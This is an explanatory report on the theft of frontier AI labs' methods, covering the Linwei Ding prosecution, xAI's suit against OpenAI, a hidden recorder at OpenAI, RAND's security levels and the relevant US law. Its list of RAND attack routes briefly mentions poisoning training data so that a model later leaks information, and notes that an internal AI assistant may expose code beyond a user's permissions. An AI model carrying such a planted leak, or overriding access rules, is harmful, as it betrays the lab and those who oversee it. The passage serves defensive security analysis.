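Google found out about the copying in December 2023, about a year and a half after it began. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* gives the prosecutors' account. Google received an alert that Ding had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned about his presentation to investors, and the FBI searched his house and his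 cloud account. Ding had also arranged for someone else to scan his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

Accounts of how much he took vary. In the first charges, prosecutors alleged more than 500 files, and in later ones more than 1,000. After the trial, the Justice Department put the figure at more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), relying on earlier Reuters coverage, gives 14,000 pages in total, 105 of them containing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* gives 105 documents rather than pages, which is probably right, since 105 documents of about 20 pages each would match the Justice Department's figure.

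The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built from graphics processors. They also included a network card Google designed for fast communication between machines, the software that lets chips exchange data, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list doesn't include model weights, training text or a recipe for training a model.

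So the most famous theft of AI secrets mostly didn't involve the kind of know-how that makes one model better than another. Only some of the software would count as an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense. The files could still have been valuable to a follower, because papers seldom cover such infrastructure. Ding had also worked on such software, so he could have explained parts of the documents that an outsider would not understand. But a follower would have needed a manufacturer to make the chips, and would have had to adapt Google's software to whatever hardware it could get.

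### From fourteen convictions to seven

The case has changed several times since Ding's arrest, and some descriptions of him as a convicted spy are out of date.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First indictment | Four counts of trade secret theft |
| February 2025 | New indictment | Seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | Verdict after an 11-day trial | Guilty on all 14 counts |
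| June 2026 | Ding's request for a new trial | Refused |
| August 2026 | Judge's ruling on espionage | Acquitted on those seven counts; theft convictions stand |
| September 2026 | Sentence | One day less than 12 months in prison |

Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that a foreign government must also have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. In August, the judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

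The prosecutors' evidence included Ding's application to a government-backed programme in Shanghai that attracts skilled people to China. In the application, he wrote that he would help China achieve "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The Justice Department also said he had intended to help two entities that the Chinese government controls. But the judge was concerned with what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding did not apply to the programme until late 2023. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that the trial had produced "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

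The ruling does not rule out that China's government benefited. Prosecutors proved a theft but "did not prove a state", according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. This distinction matters less to a lab worried about losing its methods than it does in court, because a Chinese start-up can use a stolen document whether or not it has ties to the state.

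At the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but either way Ding got hundreds of confidential files out of Google without particularly sophisticated methods.

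The federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria considered this too lenient and added two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Under the guidelines, the recommended sentence for theft generally rises with the financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court found little measurable loss. Google still had everything Ding copied and could go on using it. The sentence doesn't show what a competitor might have gained from the files.

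Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could read much of the material, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it. The jury rejected the defence. Its verdict does not establish that the know-how spread, because a jury can convict someone of stealing trade secrets without finding that the secrets helped anyone build anything.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

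### Sanctions on the companies around Ding

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" on or after 5 January 2023, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding had started copying files more than seven months before that date, so only his later copying and his December 2023 download of the files to his own computer fall within that period.

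The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for part ownership. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding's appearance at its event shows that MiraclePlus gave him a chance to find investors, but not that it invested or knew about the stolen files. The government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders settle the dispute.

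China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The American case against Zhisuan doesn't refute that claim, which is too broad to test against one start-up. Zhisuan is also not one of the Chinese developers whose models have come close to the frontier. It reportedly developed a software platform for training models, and no public evidence shows that it built the supercomputer Ding promised investors.

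The sanctions may freeze the companies' American assets and restrict their access to banks. MiraclePlus has more to lose than Zhisuan, because it has backed many other start-ups, including the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot. If the sanctions deter anyone, it will probably be investors who might otherwise be careless about where a founder's technology comes from.

### xAI's claims against Li and OpenAI

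xAI has tried to use the civil courts to stop its know-how from reaching a competitor. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, over confidential information that he had allegedly taken. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had recruited its engineers in order to obtain secrets about the Grok chatbot, including source code.

Li was central to both lawsuits. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*, xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in certain training techniques and had pressed Li for information while recruiting him, so that it could compete with Grok 4. If this is true, OpenAI was seeking the kind of knowledge that papers omit. OpenAI denied acquiring any of xAI's secrets, and its lawyers wrote that it did not "need or want" them. Li also denies wrongdoing.

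Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but gave xAI until 17 March to file a revised version. She permanently dismissed that version on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

Her reasoning depends on the difference between hiring someone who may know secrets and persuading that person to hand them over. Employers normally ask candidates about their previous work, and if a court treated such questions as evidence of theft, any company could be sued after interviewing someone from a competitor. xAI therefore needed to describe something OpenAI had done to get Li to reveal secrets, or show that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed them.

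For example, an interviewer might ask a candidate to describe a difficult training run. The candidate could explain in general terms how to diagnose a fault, or could reveal the exact settings of a former employer's unreleased model. The interviewer may not realise that those settings are secret. Asking the candidate to bring the training code to the next meeting would be much closer to what xAI alleged.

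xAI did not describe conduct of that kind. Judge Lin wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. She also found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that its former employees used stolen information once they were at OpenAI.

The judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI before xAI had to prove anything, although some news reports concluded that it had "failed to prove" its case. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would break the law. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* quotes the judge's actual finding that xAI "failed to sufficiently allege a connection" between OpenAI and the alleged conduct of xAI's former employees.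 The dismissal clears OpenAI of these claims but doesn't establish whether Li took anything. xAI's separate case against him continues.

xAI could search its own computers for evidence against Li, but it had little view of what he said in interviews or of what happened inside OpenAI afterwards.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors later charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer, with intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations.

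According to the criminal complaint, someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Investigators think it had been there since about 28 September. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside the room, and on 5 October it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

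OpenAI dismissed the engineer, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He first appeared in court four days later, and the court scheduled a hearing for 19 October on whether to keep him in custody, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. The charge concerns recording conversations and doesn't require prosecutors to show that he obtained a trade secret.

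The complaint doesn't say what the arrested employee wanted to do with the recordings, and investigators have not publicly linked him to the Saudi government or any other. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan wanted information that file security would not have protected. Prosecutors said people used the room to discuss sensitive research, unreleased products and dealings with governments and business partners. Executives probably talk more often about plans and results than about the settings of a training run, but a competitor could still get a useful hint from a recording of one meeting, such as that a new method works.

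OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, if investigators have the date right. Google took about a year and a half to discover Ding's copying. We can't infer much from this about which company has better security, because a cleaner or an engineer looking for a cable can stumble on a recorder, while copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

### Hackers and foreign states

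The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the break-in but did not announce it publicly, the newspaper reported. They reasoned that the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

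A staff forum can contain valuable know-how even without code, such as the reasons for a setting or a warning about an approach that failed. But nobody has publicly identified which discussions the hacker read or shown that another developer obtained them.

A later criminal case concerns Google's hardware but is less relevant to frontier models than Ding's. In February 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers for allegedly taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of the material to Iran. The secrets concerned processors for mobile devices, including how they protect data. Such designs have commercial and possibly military value, but a follower couldn't learn from them how to train a large language model.

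There seems to be no public confirmation that a foreign intelligence service has stolen weights or training methods from a frontier lab. States have tried to get in. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malicious attachments to its employees, and that the attempt had failed. Microsoft, which has rights to much of OpenAI's technology, disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had read some of its senior leaders' emails, but it had found no evidence that they had reached its AI systems. Two months later, it said the hackers had also got into some of its source code.

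### What the known cases can show

Employees or former employees are the suspects in most of these cases, so labs have reason to worry about people who already have access. But this doesn't show that insiders commit most thefts, because outsiders may be caught less often.

Suppose insiders commit 10 thefts and labs discover half of them, while outside hackers commit 50 and labs discover one. The public record will contain five thefts by insiders and one by a hacker, even though hackers committed five times as many. The record would look the same if hackers had committed only two thefts and labs had discovered one. Without knowing how often labs miss each kind of theft, we can't infer the real numbers from the known cases.

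Labs probably miss more thefts by capable hackers than by employees. An employee uses a company account, works with colleagues and may have to explain an absence. Ding also advertised his experience with Google's technology to a room full of investors. A state intelligence service has more practice at hiding its tracks and no need to attract investors. Labs could therefore overlook a theft by such a service, but this isn't evidence that a large undetected theft has happened.

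Labs may also keep quiet about thefts they have discovered. More than a year passed between the break-in at OpenAI's forum and the first public report of it. A company has to consider its reputation, its investors and the risk that a court case will reveal more about the stolen material. Prosecutors tend to bring cases in which they can identify a suspect within reach of an American court. Both tendencies make arrests of employees in California more likely to become public than intrusions from abroad.

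The lack of a known link between a theft and a frontier model is also hard to interpret, because a finished model seldom shows where its developers learned a technique. Thieves may have taken mostly what a well-funded follower could learn more easily by hiring people, reading papers or distilling another company's model. Or stolen methods may have helped developers who mixed them with their own work and have good reason not to mention them.

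Better evidence would be a follower's internal records showing that it received a particular stolen method, tested it and adopted it. Ding's case includes a large quantity of documents and a company, Zhisuan, that promised to copy Google's system, but no evidence that Zhisuan tested or adopted a stolen method. It may have lacked the money and chips to get that far.

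## What would it take for a lab to keep its methods secret?

A lab can protect its methods from amateurs, criminals and many of its own mistakes with the kind of security that defence contractors already have. To protect them from a determined foreign intelligence service, it would have to control where its researchers work, whom they talk to and where they travel, and it would probably need a government's help. The fullest description of what this involves is a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which extends a framework that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had developed for model weights two years earlier.

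### How RAND did its study

In May 2025 RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for ten specialists, and another ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past cases of espionage and theft. Participants judged whether attackers of a given strength could use each route to a lab's methods, and whether defences could stop them. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and adjusted the proposed defences where the two sets of scores didn't match.

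The results are expert opinion, and nobody tested the defences by attacking a lab. Only one participant was an AI researcher, so the group knew more about espionage than about how much a rule would slow down a training project. The published report also omits the scores, because the appendix that should contain them covers compartmentalization instead, so outsiders can't check how far the experts agreed about any particular route.

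Brass-Gershovich and colleagues try to work out what a lab would probably have to do to keep a particular method from a particular adversary. They take no position on which methods deserve protection.

### Attackers and their routes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the effort they can put into a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobby hackers |
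| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

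A disloyal employee belongs in class 3 even with no budget. The employee already has access, and RAND thinks defending against insiders takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal gang.

The 44 routes fall into nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a lab's computers, use stolen passwords, break the system that controls access, or get around it, for example by finding a forgotten backup copy. They can exploit AI tools, manipulate people, intercept data or conversations, get into buildings, or go through suppliers. A real operation would usually combine several of these.

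RAND took 38 of the routes from its earlier work on weights and added six. One is to tamper with training data so that a model later leaks information. The other five are questioning people in casual conversation, approaching former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, watching or listening from outside the building, and hiding devices inside it. These five matter more for methods than for weights because a person can understand a method from a few words or a glimpse of a whiteboard. An early example of a hidden device is the carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow in 1945, which had a listening device inside that the Americans didn't find until 1952.

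The experts worried most about human sources, a route they considered highly feasible for attackers of every class. They thought even a class 1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, gullible staff and tampered software. These routes work mainly because the defender makes a mistake. Later events fit this judgment, including Anthropic's exposure of its plans for Mythos and the break-in at Mercor.

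A lab's own AI systems can also undermine its access rules. An assistant that can search all of the company's code may show an employee code from a project they don't have permission to see.

### A researcher's day at each level

Each of RAND's five insight security levels is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. To show how the levels work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invented a researcher, Dr. Chen, who decides what data a frontier lab should collect next. Another team has a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data. In a lab with no precautions, she asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. She saves a copy on her laptop, and nobody can find out later how many other copies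 exist.

Level 1 hardly changes her day. She needs more than a password to log in, and the company encrypts and records its internal messages. But like any employee, she can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe, and so can a thief who gets one employee's login.

At level 2, Chen can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends her a short summary. No software enforces this, so it depends on managers being disciplined. The company also decides which browser extensions she may install and can erase her work phone remotely. Opportunistic professional hackers should now fail in most cases, and one who takes over Chen's account won't find the recipe there.

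The arrangement becomes formal at level 3. Chen's project has the codeword SUMMIT and the recipe belongs to ALPINE, and each has its own list of authorised people and confidentiality agreement. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. Because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert. Chen can't work on her own laptop or use a USB stick, and has to lock up her notebooks when she leaves her desk. The company checks recruits' backgrounds, and its software looks for changes in employees' behaviour. These measures should stop criminal gangs and insiders like Linwei Ding.

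Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and it affects Chen's private life. She may need permission to travel abroad, and the security team may require her to disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure her. At work she leaves her phone outside, uses a network with no Wi-Fi, and goes through a check on her way out. She can't use a coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. Two people from ALPINE have to approve her request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT computer still can't read ALPINE's files. The lab may also plant slightly altered training recipes to see which version turns up outside. This could backfire if a researcher relies on a setting the security team has changed.

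At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Her question goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare an answer in a separate, shielded building, and a security officer reviews it. The lab moves the answer on a storage device, with two people present, and wipes the device afterwards. Chen can't work from home, and the lab might require her to live on or near the site. Only people with a security clearance from a single country can see the most sensitive methods, so she might lose access if she is a foreign national. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

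### Why compartments matter so much

From level 2 upwards, secrecy depends mostly on compartmentalization. A lab can't lock away its methods as it can its weights, because researchers have to read, discuss and change a method to use it.

Suppose a hidden transmitter can send 100 bits a second without anyone noticing. It would need about 5,000 years to send the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, but only eight seconds to send a 100-character sentence.

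If a lab can't stop small leaks, it can still reduce the number of people who have something to leak. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

P = 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks is about 13% with 200 people and 82% with 20. To get the same result without reducing the number of people, the lab would have to make each of them ten times less likely to leak. The 1% is an invented figure, and real leaks are not independent, since one spy may recruit a colleague. The calculation also leaves out hackers, but dividing the methods into compartments limits them too, because an attacker who wants everything has to break into each one.

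RAND doubts that guarding only a few top secrets would be enough, so each lab has to decide how to divide up its work. It might separate model design from data processing, for instance, or current products from future research.

Chen's summary also shows a drawback of compartments. Someone in ALPINE has to guess what Chen needs to know, and she can't check the recipe for anything that person missed. If AI researchers are no better than Collins's laser builders at knowing which details matter, some summaries will leave out important ones, and neither team may realise it.

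### What the leading labs do now

Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where they can't bring outside computers or phones, according to Mint. It also limits where employees' badges will let them in, and in the summer of 2025 it told staff that it was restricting outside applications and AI systems. "Those open environments will become more constrained," said Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering there. Phones are a risk because monitoring downloads wouldn't catch someone photographing a screen. In a recent case, an engineer in India photographed information about a future phone chip on his computer screen, and later posted photos of company presentations on social media.

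SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy called "information tenting", under which few employees can see an important algorithm or discuss it in shared spaces. OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners and began to use computers that never connect to the internet. The tenting policy separates even senior staff from one another by project, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI had also hired a former security chief of the software company Palantir and put a retired army general, Paul Nakasone, on its board.

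The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, who said the company sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1 because it suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. But fingerprint scanners can't stop a customer from saving a model's answers. If prosecutors are right about the hidden recorder, the new controls also didn't keep an engineer out of an executive conference room.

Anthropic has published more about its security than most labs. In 2025 it said it had met a standard meant to protect its weights from most attackers, though not from state programmes that specifically target it. It has since described some stronger measures, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary. One lets only approved programs run on its computers. Another limits how fast data can leave its network, which makes it much harder to steal an enormous file of weights but hardly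 any harder to steal a training recipe that fits on one page. Anthropic has also published a roadmap for further improvements over roughly the next year.

These measures didn't prevent several lapses in the spring of 2026. The plans and Claude Code's source code were exposed, and an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day Anthropic launched it for selected organisations. The group could use the model, but there is no indication that it learned how Anthropic had trained it.

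Labs' public security promises are mostly about protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists model weight security as a common element. A company could keep such a promise and still let most of its researchers read most of its methods.

### How outsiders have rated them

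Assessments of lab security from 2024 were harsh. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that leading labs "treat security as an afterthought". Gladstone AI, a company that had studied the labs for the US State Department, reached a similar view. One of its founders, Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one lab was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's had appeared in China.

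The story is second-hand, since Harris was repeating what an employee of the lab had told Gladstone. The State Department also pointed out that the company's assessment didn't necessarily represent the government's views. But if the official did reason this way, it was a mistake, because a thief might keep a stolen method for internal use, and a Chinese lab could produce a similar model without stealing anything, as DeepSeek may have done seven months later.

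*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most recent overall judgment, placing frontier labs at roughly level 3 of RAND's scale for weights. That judgment isn't based on an audit, and it has little bearing on methods. For methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest only that many labs may already have the measures of levels 1 and 2. In the story of Dr. Chen, they label level 1 "current best practice", although it lets any employee read any recipe.

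Google's phone-free rooms and OpenAI's offline computers resemble measures that RAND reserves for level 4. A few such measures don't bring a lab up to that level, because an attacker will use whichever route remains open. From what is public, the leading labs probably protect their methods at about level 2 or 3, with stronger protection for a few projects. This is a rough guess, because there seems to be no independent audit of any lab against the levels for insights.

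### What stronger security would cost

RAND expects levels 1 and 2 to be little trouble and level 3 to cause noticeable friction. Levels 4 and 5, which the experts disagreed about most, would probably change how a lab works altogether. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought shielded rooms and similar protections were essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that stronger security would be expensive. They differed over whether a lab's methods are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

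Nobody has published a good estimate of how much level 4 would slow research, but an invented example shows why even a modest loss matters. Suppose level 4 makes a lab's research 20% slower and keeps rivals from learning each new method for three months longer. The lab loses 2.4 months of progress every year but gains the three months only once, so the loss cancels the gain after 15 months. From then on, the lab would have been further ahead with weaker security. This assumes that rivals can maintain their own pace. If they depend heavily on the lab's methods, the delay slows them down too, and the stricter security helps the lab for longer.

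Strict rules make the most sense when a lab is far ahead and its followers contribute little of their own. At present the leading labs are close together. A lab that tightened its security alone would bear the whole burden, while its rivals could keep working openly and learning from published papers.

Recruitment could also suffer. Researchers can choose between several rich employers, and some would turn down a job that limited their travel or required them to report on their relationships. If such rules drove existing staff to competitors, the lab would lose methods through the channel that RAND's experts feared most. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs survey their staff before tightening the rules and offer flexible working arrangements and counselling. These measures might help at level 3 or 4, but level 5 leaves little room for flexible working because researchers have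 to be in a particular building.

The clearance requirement would be even harder for a private company to meet. Governments decide who gets a security clearance, and frontier labs employ people from many countries. A lab that let only cleared citizens do its most sensitive work would lose some of its best researchers or have to move them to other projects.

### Could a company reach the highest level?

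In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly resist the most capable states. They argue that frontier labs need rules that fit their work, that they can update, and that interfere as little as possible with productivity. The draft makes the highest level of security look more achievable for weights and code, which can stay inside a data centre. But a secure data centre can't prevent researchers from talking about what they know outside work.

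Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company may need a government's help with some of the level 5 measures, though they don't say the level is impossible for a company to reach. Shielded buildings need official accreditation, and the lab would have to buy equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers. A lab could try to limit the burden by applying level 5 only to a handful of people working on one or two methods. That might work for an early research project, but it would be much harder once the method went into a product, because engineers who run the model for millions of customers may need to understand the method too.

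Government help has drawbacks. In a separate report on the state's role, RAND warns that very strict requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder for small companies to compete. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a guarded building and wait for its staff to get clearances, but a start-up with thirty researchers may run out of money while it waits.

Time is another obstacle. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months, according to an article in War on the Rocks. RAND therefore advises labs that may one day need level 4 or 5 to start planning the buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now. By the time these are ready, many of today's methods will be public or out of date, so a lab would be paying mainly to protect discoveries it hasn't yet made.

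## What can the law restrict?

A lab can discipline its own staff, but it needs a court or a government to stop a former employee, a rival or a foreign customer. American law is strong against people who steal documents or break a promise of confidentiality, but it does little to restrict what spreads through papers, experience and conversation. No general statute forbids people from sharing a method for training AI models.

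### Trade secrets

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing a trade secret a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. Both laws define a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A training recipe or a scoring guide can qualify. A lab that lets every employee read every recipe weakens its own case, so some of RAND's security measures also help in court.

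In a civil case, the owner has to show either that the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of confidence, or that the defendant used or disclosed it with reason to know that it came from someone who had obtained it that way. The court can forbid further use and award damages. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

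Prosecutors have to prove more. For ordinary trade secret theft, which carries up to 10 years in prison, they must show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later overturned that part of the verdict because he thought prosecutors had not proved this element.

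The statutes allow independent discovery and reverse engineering. When several good teams are working on the same problem, a defendant can often claim to have had the idea independently, and the owner has to prove otherwise. Under the 2016 act, a judge also can't stop people from taking a job just because of what they know, and can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence that they are likely to misuse a secret. Researchers can therefore use their general skills at a new employer, and xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove that a hire involved theft.

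Trade secret protection has no expiry date, but according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, it may disappear once the information is no longer confidential. A lab can sue the person who leaked a method, but it can't make the method secret again after everyone in the field has read it. Copyright still covers the text of a program after a leak, but not the method behind it, so a programmer who understands leaked code can write a new program that works the same way.

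Trade secret laws don't cover distillation well. A lab sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, so it can hardly call each answer a secret. Studying a purchased product is also normally lawful reverse engineering. The best precedent for the labs may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a company used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that copying so many quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. No court seems to have applied this ruling to a language model.

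A lab can also sue for breach of contract, if it can find the customer behind the reseller. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't cover people who misuse access they are entitled to. The Act may still cover access through fake accounts. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that the hacking and trade secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, industrial-scale extraction.

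### Job changes

A non-compete bars a researcher from working for a rival, so the former employer doesn't have to prove what the researcher told the rival. California has refused to enforce such terms since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions, chiefly for people who sell a business. Since 2024 the state has applied this to non-competes signed anywhere, and employers who try to enforce one break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, therefore can't use non-competes to keep departing researchers from joining rivals.

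Other American states have different rules on noncompete agreements, and there is no uniform federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the commission stopped defending it in 2025.

In Britain, courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and lasts no longer than that interest requires. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes to keep some of its British staff away from competitors while paying their salaries. The restriction reportedly lasted six months for some developers working on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. A researcher who hears about the clause in advance may prefer an employer in California. China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technicians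 and others with a duty of confidentiality, provided the employer pays compensation.

American competition law forbids competing labs from agreeing not to hire one another's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies give up agreements not to approach each other's employees, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the workers. The department has since treated such agreements as possible crimes unless they are part of a real collaboration. Companies can agree to a limited restriction if a joint project needs it, but not as a general way to keep know-how in. For example, a lab's cloud provider could agree not to recruit the engineers the lab sends to work with it.

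### Export controls on technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Technology here includes know-how. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which is called a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a plan can count as a release, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford.

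BIS's *Deemed exports* adds that the rule doesn't apply to people who have become American citizens or permanent residents. A Chinese-born researcher with a green card can therefore hear whatever an American-born colleague can. If the same researcher moved to Beijing and explained a controlled technology to a company there, that would be an ordinary export.

Two exemptions take most open research out of export controls. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts information that anyone can obtain without restriction. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. If a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the regulations apply to that result again. A lab might therefore need a licence to explain a secret method to one foreign employee, but not to publish the same method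 on its website.

In practice the lab would seldom need a licence for that employee either. The requirement depends on the control list, the recipient and the intended use, and the list seems to have no entry for methods of training general language models. In 2020 BIS did control one narrow kind of AI software, for training networks to analyse satellite images and similar data, but not the know-how for writing such software. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients that deemed exports were covered, but noted that the list had no separate entry for technology related to the software.

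### The rule on model weights and what replaced it

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the weights control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published ones, so each stronger open model would have released more closed models from control. The rule didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code, so a lab's training methods would mostly have remained outside it. It also wouldn't have stopped distillation.

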